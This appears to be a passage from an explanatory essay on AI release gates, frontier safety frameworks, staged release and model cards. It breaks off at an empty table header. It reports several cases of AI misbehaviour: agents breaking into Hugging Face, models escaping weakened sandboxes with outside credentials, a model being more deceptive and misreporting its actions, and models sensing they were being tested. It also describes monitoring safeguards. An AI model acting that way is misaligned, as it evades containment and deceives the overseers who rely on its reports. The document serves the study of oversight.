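### The invented model's complete gate

The invented developer now wants to move version 1.0 from hosted general availability to a public download. Everything below is invented.

| Criterion | Type | Condition | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Blocking | At least 334 of 400 tasks in the registered run | 336 | Met |
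| Outside rerun | Blocking | Within 10 tasks of the developer's score | 331 | Met |
| Retraining for attacks | Blocking | The outside team finds no serious problem | None found | Met |
| Hosted use | Blocking | 95% confidence that serious failures affect fewer than 1 session in a million | None in 6.5 million sessions | Met |
| Partners | Blocking | At least 10 of 15 still using it eight weeks after they have to pay | 9 | **Not met** |
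| File identity | Blocking | The download matches the tested file | Hashes match | Met |
| Lead over the previous model | Review | At least 12 more tasks, and too many to put down to chance | 18 more | Met |
| Expert objections | Review | Each has a written answer | One, answered | Met |

- **Rule:** the weights stay private if the model misses any blocking criterion or lacks evidence for one. If it misses a review criterion, the decider has to explain in writing why the release can go ahead.
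- **Decider:** the head of quality, whose name is on the public record.
- **Waivers:** the chief executive can waive a review criterion, in public and for up to 90 days. Nobody can waive a blocking one.
- **Retries:** none, except after a fault listed in the plan.
- **Expiry:** six months, or earlier if one of the listed changes reopens the gate.
- **Rollback:** the previous hosted version stays ready until the pass expires.

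The outsiders' score of 331 is below the threshold of 334, but their criterion requires only that the two runs agree. The plan uses the registered run to decide whether the model reaches the threshold.

The decider holds back the weights because only nine companies stayed. The sales team objects that one of the six that left had frozen all its software spending, and that even a good model would miss this criterion one time in five. Both points may be true, but the plan made no exception for budget freezes, and looking for reasons to excuse departures after counting them would favour the model. The hosted version stays on sale because it has already passed the gate for that stage.

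The developer publishes the table, including the failure, and interviews the six companies. To try again with the same weights, it must register a second attempt with thirty new companies, at least eighteen of which must stay. A model that 73% of companies would keep has a 96% chance of passing the second attempt, compared with 80% for the first. If only 42% of companies would keep the model, allowing a second attempt raises its overall chance of passing from about 5% to about 8%, and the developer must state this next to the result. The other results remain valid until they expire. If fewer than eighteen companies stay, the model remains a hosted product.

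## Staged release and safety thresholds at frontier developers

The invented developer's gate mostly protects customers from a false claim. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually hold a model back because they worry that people could misuse it or that it might do something nobody asked for. They manage this risk with staged release, which OpenAI made well known in 2019, and with safety thresholds that they publish in advance.

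### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text it receives. The company had trained four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only the smallest because it feared that people would use the others to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest on 5 November.

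Between these steps, OpenAI searched for signs of misuse online, tested how well software could recognise the model's writing, and tracked others building similar models. It also gave the larger versions to outside researchers before releasing them to the public. In a Cornell University study, readers rated the credibility of the model's articles at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small final gain made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

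Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Some accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Others complained that academics couldn't check its results without the weights, while a determined group could build its own model. Two recent Brown University graduates did so in August 2019, publishing a model about the same size as the largest GPT-2.

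OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave outsiders nine months to study the model, and the delay doesn't seem to have harmed anyone. But OpenAI never announced which finding would stop the next release, so it's hard to tell whether any result would have changed its plan. The lack of visible misuse was also weak evidence that the next version was safe to release, because people who misuse a model tend to hide it and the versions already released were less capable than the one OpenAI was deciding about.

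In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a scale with six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let more outsiders examine a system but leave the developer with less control over misuse. A "downloadable" model can still come without its training data or code, so outsiders may be able to run very different checks on two models that companies both call open. The five-stage ladder for the invented model sorts releases by who gets access, and Solaiman's scale also covers what they get access to.

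### What a safety framework fixes in advance

A safety framework is a policy in which a company makes commitments before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The core of a framework is an if-then rule. It names a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, the safeguard the company must then have in place, and who decides whether that safeguard is good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, lists other elements, such as conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy.

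OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

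A developer wants its model to reach a benchmark threshold, as with the invented model's 334 tasks, but reaching a capability threshold brings extra cost and delay. A company therefore benefits from testing halfheartedly. In a 2024 review of its own record, published on its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

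### How measurable the thresholds are

The table compares one threshold from each of three developers. The Google DeepMind entry comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | Who decides | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
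| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | The company's leadership, on its advisory group's recommendation | The company |
| Google DeepMind | A model helps with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal councils | The company |

Anthropic's research threshold, a doubling of the pace at which AI systems' abilities improve, comes closest to a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that, in a normal year, uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of ninefold (3 × 3). At double that pace, the developer would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without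 much help from AI.

Still, this threshold couldn't be checked automatically by code. It also requires that AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, and Anthropic may count expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders can therefore know what Anthropic considers dangerous, but not which test result would show that a model has reached that point.

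The other two are harder to measure. "Many well-protected systems" doesn't specify how many systems or how well protected they must be. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an estimate of harm across society, though the company also sets lower alert thresholds, like the one Gemini 2.5 Pro reached, which are useful when the main threshold is vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law, also estimates the severity and probability of harm, using a method the company describes as at an early stage.

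*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 revision, also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

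### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can follow how its thresholds and safeguards have changed. The first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the extra time would prevent rushed tests. The old policy had also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale before the next round. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't support confident predictions of this kind, and said so in the new policy.

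In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Even if the old wording was unrealistic, narrowing a requirement just before it takes effect invites the suspicion that the company couldn't meet it.

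Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

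Anthropic keeps a stricter commitment for one situation. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, the company will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment may seldom apply, since rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

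People who follow these policies closely disagreed about Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

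Both points can be right. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, but some people relied on this one when choosing where to work and whom to support. The new policy is a weaker release gate because it replaces most of the old stopping rules with a duty to explain. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months stating whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve it.

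### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The paper gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

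Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved greatly by borrowing from one another. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

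The weaknesses that matter most for a release gate are in the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Many qualified serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate" and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry, since each company can point to another that has already lowered its own.

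The percentages depend on a demanding benchmark that one of the study's authors had helped develop in an earlier paper, and the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's 34% refers to its policy before the 2026 rewrite. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a company that behaves carefully but writes vaguely would score badly. But vague writing is itself a problem when outsiders have to hold a company to its word. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

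### Restricted models and a government veto, April to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. It had warned that malicious hackers could exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so.

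The US government became involved in June, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. Officials could examine a model's national security risks for up to 30 days before its public release. The order described participation as voluntary, and the government first intervened before it had finished the framework.

Anthropic released two models that month, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos. Days later it took both offline for everyone, including Americans, to comply with a directive from Trump that blocked only foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Fable had by then been unavailable for two weeks.

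OpenAI then restricted its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 government-approved customers could use it, and OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI said the model did not cross its risk threshold and was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks. Its published rules therefore did not require the limit, but the company still chose a phased release because of uncertainty about combining the model with other tools.

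The next restriction followed the framework more closely. During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 7 August it determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

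OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards the company added. Programs check a model's activity while it works and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to prove it a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This rule makes stopping the default when evidence is missing, and few release decisions have one as clear.

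### A cancelled launch, an accord and a pause

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal finding that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately.

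This is the clearest public example of a frontier developer stopping a launch because a finished model failed. Better effort did not make up for worse honesty, so OpenAI treated both failings as blocking criteria. Both concern how the model behaves and don't have much to do with dangerous abilities. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat behavior as a reason to block a launch. But it published neither the threshold nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed narrowly or whether earlier models would have passed.

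Google also chose a limited release for Gemini 4 Argon that autumn.

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after deployment;
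- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It also lacks most of what a release gate needs. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the four layers include no score or finding that would stop a release. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as part of complying with the accord, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

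On 18 November, two days after signing those agreements, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The model needs a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI concentrates on containing the model in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. For the public stage, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. These stages resemble the invented developer's ladder, except that OpenAI's first review comes before its own staff may use the model.

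On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, the company had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but warned that this was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the company's whole programme. Under Anthropic's policy, the determination requires the company to have an outside reviewer assess any Risk Report on such models that it has heavily redacted, but does not require it to stop.

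On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), though that headline and many others described a delayed release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the start of pretraining, the first and longest phase, moved from November to January. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

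The essay contained two further restrictions. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused some launches. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on the general release of some newer models until misuse filters improve. Products already on sale were unaffected. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier.

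Tech Trenches is sceptical of the whole announcement. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, so part of the news was old. No outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did move, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, and that seems right. A six-week delay is also a real sacrifice, as Amodei argued, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic published no condition for resuming, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumed because it met a standard or because a set date arrived.

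### Should a government approve the first users?

Supporters of government review can point to a larger version of the GPT-2 problem. A developer chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and earns money from the release, and misjudging the risk of cyberattacks would mostly harm people who aren't its customers. Officials may also know about threats the company doesn't. Anthropic itself had called Mythos dangerous. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the company had frightened Washington but that there was "some truth to it".

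OpenAI complied with the request over GPT-5.6 Sol but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, attacked the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also have. If he is right, the withdrawal deprived American customers of a useful tool without hindering attackers.

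The government was also not neutral. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment, but the administration hadn't finished its review framework, so no one could check the decision against a rule written beforehand.

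The disagreement is more about how a government may stop a release than whether it may. In his November essay Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models and that regulators be able to block releases they consider too risky. That power would be much easier to defend if officials had to name the dangerous ability, show that the model adds to what is already available, and decide within a fixed period such as the 30 days in the June order. Choosing individual customers is harder to justify because it lets officials favour some companies over their competitors, and OpenAI hadn't published the list.

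### Frontier practice and the three-part gate

| Point | Three-part gate | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the claim true, and does the artifact work for its users? | Is it safe to give more people access? |
| Reproduction | An outside team gets the same result and may publish | Outside evaluators test some models, but the public can rarely rerun the tests |
| Threshold | A number that the developer registers before the test | A dangerous ability that the developer describes in words |
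| Real use | Faults, complaints and whether customers stay | Mainly misuse and models that exceed their instructions |
| Decider | A named person outside the training team | Senior management, and in June 2026 the government |
| Consequence of a bad result | The artifact stays at its present stage | More safeguards, fewer users, a delay or a cancelled launch |

Frontier developers have good reasons for some of these differences. Publishing weapons tests is dangerous, and a model might hide its abilities when it suspects it is being tested. They have less excuse for withholding the result. Before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could have registered a requirement that the model report its own actions at least as accurately as its predecessor, then published both models' rates when it failed. Nobody could misuse that information, and customers would have learned how far to trust the older model.

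A restricted release can protect the public while defenders repair their systems, but it provides little evidence that a wider release would be safe. If none of 20 approved customers misuses a model, the true share of misusers among similar customers could still be as high as 14%, since a 14% share would produce no misusers in a group of 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Customers in a wider release also won't be similar, because the approval process is meant to keep out people who might do harm.

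The gate for the invented model starts only after training, when the developer's own engineers are about to use the finished model. That is early enough for a coding model of ordinary ability, but a model that might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did, needs its first gate before or during training. Frontier developers have begun to close this gap.

The invented developer can also set a capability threshold and define it more exactly than the frontier companies do. Its gate currently depends on whether an outside team that retrains the model for attacks finds a "serious problem", which is as vague as "severe harm". A better criterion, with equally invented numbers, would be that the retrained model solves at most ten more of the team's 200 secret attack tasks than the best model that anyone can already download. Each developer could then go slightly further than the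 last, so the gate also needs a fixed limit. The model must not complete any of five full attacks on well-defended test networks, even if a rival's model can.

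## Model cards and system cards compared with a gate

Outsiders usually learn about a model's tests from its model card or system card. Developers publish these cards far more often than they adopt release gates, and a developer that already writes a good card may wonder what a gate would add.

### From two pages to 319

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They pointed out that makers of electronic parts supply datasheets with test results, while people who adopted a machine-learning model had no such record. Faults often came to light only after companies had deployed a model. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face.

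The researchers proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, its version, date, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses it advises against |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results |
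| Metrics | The measures, decision thresholds and margins of error |
| Evaluation data | The test sets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data divides between groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
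| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

The "decision thresholds" in the metrics section are the cut-offs for turning a model's score into a decision, such as the toxicity score at which a filter labels a comment toxic. They are unrelated to release.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted results split by group because a good average can hide bad results for some people. One of their example cards covers software that detects smiles in photos. Its "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, but they thought the software could still be useful in an app that picks out "fun moments". A card is better than a gate here because the same figures may be acceptable to one customer and unacceptable to another.

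As language models became more capable, developers began to use cards to justify releasing them. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight of these documents. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card relied on examples of risky answers and descriptions of what the company had done about them. Later cards connect test results to the thresholds in a company's safety framework. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter protections. An outsider can follow that reasoning from the test to the decision.

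The documents also grew longer. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, and the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319. Mowshowitz noted the length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and skipped parts of the card. Yet according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards focus on the model and omit the software around it, including access controls, isolation, logging and limits on use. These safeguards often prevent a bad answer from doing damage.

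### The card for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is widely available, while organisations generally have to apply for Mythos.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from the rest of the computer. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios if both ran the full set, so chance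 could easily explain it, but the improvement over the older Mythos models is real.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a biology exercise in which expert teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic wrote that the model still makes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

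The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, all outside organisations, tested the model before release. Anthropic also disclosed a serious limit on its own evidence. Both versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

This is a lot of information, and some of it is unflattering. Readers still can't check several important points:

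- **The sandbox results.** Most readers can't use Mythos freely, and they would also need Anthropic's scenarios and its weakened sandbox.
- **The safeguards.** Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says that the protection is as strong as before. A fall in blocked requests could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and the percentage alone can't settle which.
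- **The stopping point.** Anthropic decided that the biology results did not reach its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have reached it.

Other companies' cards have similar gaps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Those tasks are probably more realistic than a public benchmark, but outsiders don't have them.

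### A complete card for a model that should have failed

A card describes what the developer found, whereas a gate specifies in advance which findings would stop the release. A developer can therefore fill in every section of a card honestly and still release a model it should have held back.

Mitchell and colleagues' second example comes close to this. Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, at first performed badly on comments that contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and users noticed. Its developers later reduced the problem, and the example card shows results for both the first version and the fifth. A card for the first version could have had all nine sections, with the bad results plotted in the seventh. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that preparing cards would lead teams to find such faults earlier, which seems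 plausible, since filling in a card requires running the tests. But the team would still have needed a rule, such as a maximum gap between groups, for the bad results to delay the launch.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposed model cards, assumes that the decision to release a model has already been made. A card is meant to accompany a model after a careful review has found that its foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable risks. The paper doesn't explain how to carry out that review, which is the part a gate covers.

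Without a threshold, a failure can also look like a success. In the invented developer's case, nine of the fifteen partner companies kept the coding model when they had to pay, one fewer than its gate required. An ordinary card could truthfully report that "most of our pilot partners became paying customers".

Developers also don't usually publish cards for models they never release, though readers would learn the most about a developer's standards from those models. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, is an example.

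### How complete cards are in practice

Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 items, each worth one point. It covers much more than cards, including training data, energy use and customers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
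| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, xAI (14), Midjourney (14) | 15 |

Part of the fall comes from the index, because Wan and colleagues replaced many items and made others harder to satisfy. But companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score is far above the 25 it received in 2023. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of effort rather than a policy of secrecy, though customers lack the information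 either way.

Small developers' cards have a different weakness, in that they often omit safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but fewer than half covered several of the categories that matter for safety. More than 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. It is a little unfair to fault the developers for this last omission, since even the largest companies can explain only parts of what happens inside their models.

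*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of its documentation. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety-related words in their cards than Qwen. Word counts are a crude measure, because a card can mention safety often without containing any evidence. The paper also criticizes sections that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe the tests, the failures testers saw or the conditions under which the safeguards break down.

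### GPT-4.1, a model without a card

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have stopped its release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 was closer to that level.

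OpenAI's reason has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested thoroughly is unlikely to add new dangerous abilities. But it can still have weaker safeguards. When GPT-4.1 later came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance, where it did worse than o3 and GPT-4o-mini. Customers who had been building on the model would have wanted both scores at launch.

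As with Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company omitted the document on the basis of a label it chose itself. The hypothetical developer avoids this by requiring a card whenever outsiders can use the model, regardless of how important it considers the model.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 removes some of this discretion because a developer's duty to publish depends on the computing power used in training, not on whether the model is the developer's best. The transparency report for a new model must include its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. The largest developers also add risk summaries. Developers can put all this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as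 they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The largest developers also have to publish their safety frameworks, so readers can compare the thresholds with the results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Illinois and New York have adopted similar laws.

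The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for more detail but makes less of it public. Developers of the most capable models have to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, which is very close to what a gate would require. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and the model report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A separate documentation form goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, and signatories need only consider making it public. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open-weight or not, to publish a summary of the model's training content.

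### Do cards become a formality?

Critics of cards can point to much of this evidence. Developers copy standard warnings into them, few customers will read 319 pages, and a company can comply with the law by publishing a document that doesn't affect its decision. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this, writing that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They also wanted outside audits.

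The best reply is that a published card gives other people something to check later. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research by comparing the card with a METR report from a few days earlier. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate referred to a newer internal model, so it doesn't prove the card wrong, but Mowshowitz could dispute the conclusion only because Anthropic had published it.

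OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a public change log. Six days after publication, the company added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The log lets readers see that this caveat came after the launch. In California, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a fine, which gives a company some reason to be careful about what it writes in a card.

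Even a card that began as a formality can become useful evidence if it makes specific claims. A figure such as "3.1% of 1,800 scenarios" can turn out to be false, unlike a warning that a model "may generate harmful content".

### A gate table inside the card

A developer can add its gate to the card as a table, preferably on the first page. Some of the format already exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to judge each capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". *Evaluation Cards* marks whether outsiders can rerun a test and who reported the score, and flags scores for the same test that differ by more than 5%. A gate table also needs pass marks, which *Evaluation Cards* deliberately omits, and an estimate of how much scores vary by chance, which its 5% rule ignores.

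Here are three rows for the hosted version of the invented coding model, using the results from its gate.

| Criterion | Registered threshold | Developer's result | Outside team's result | Status | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
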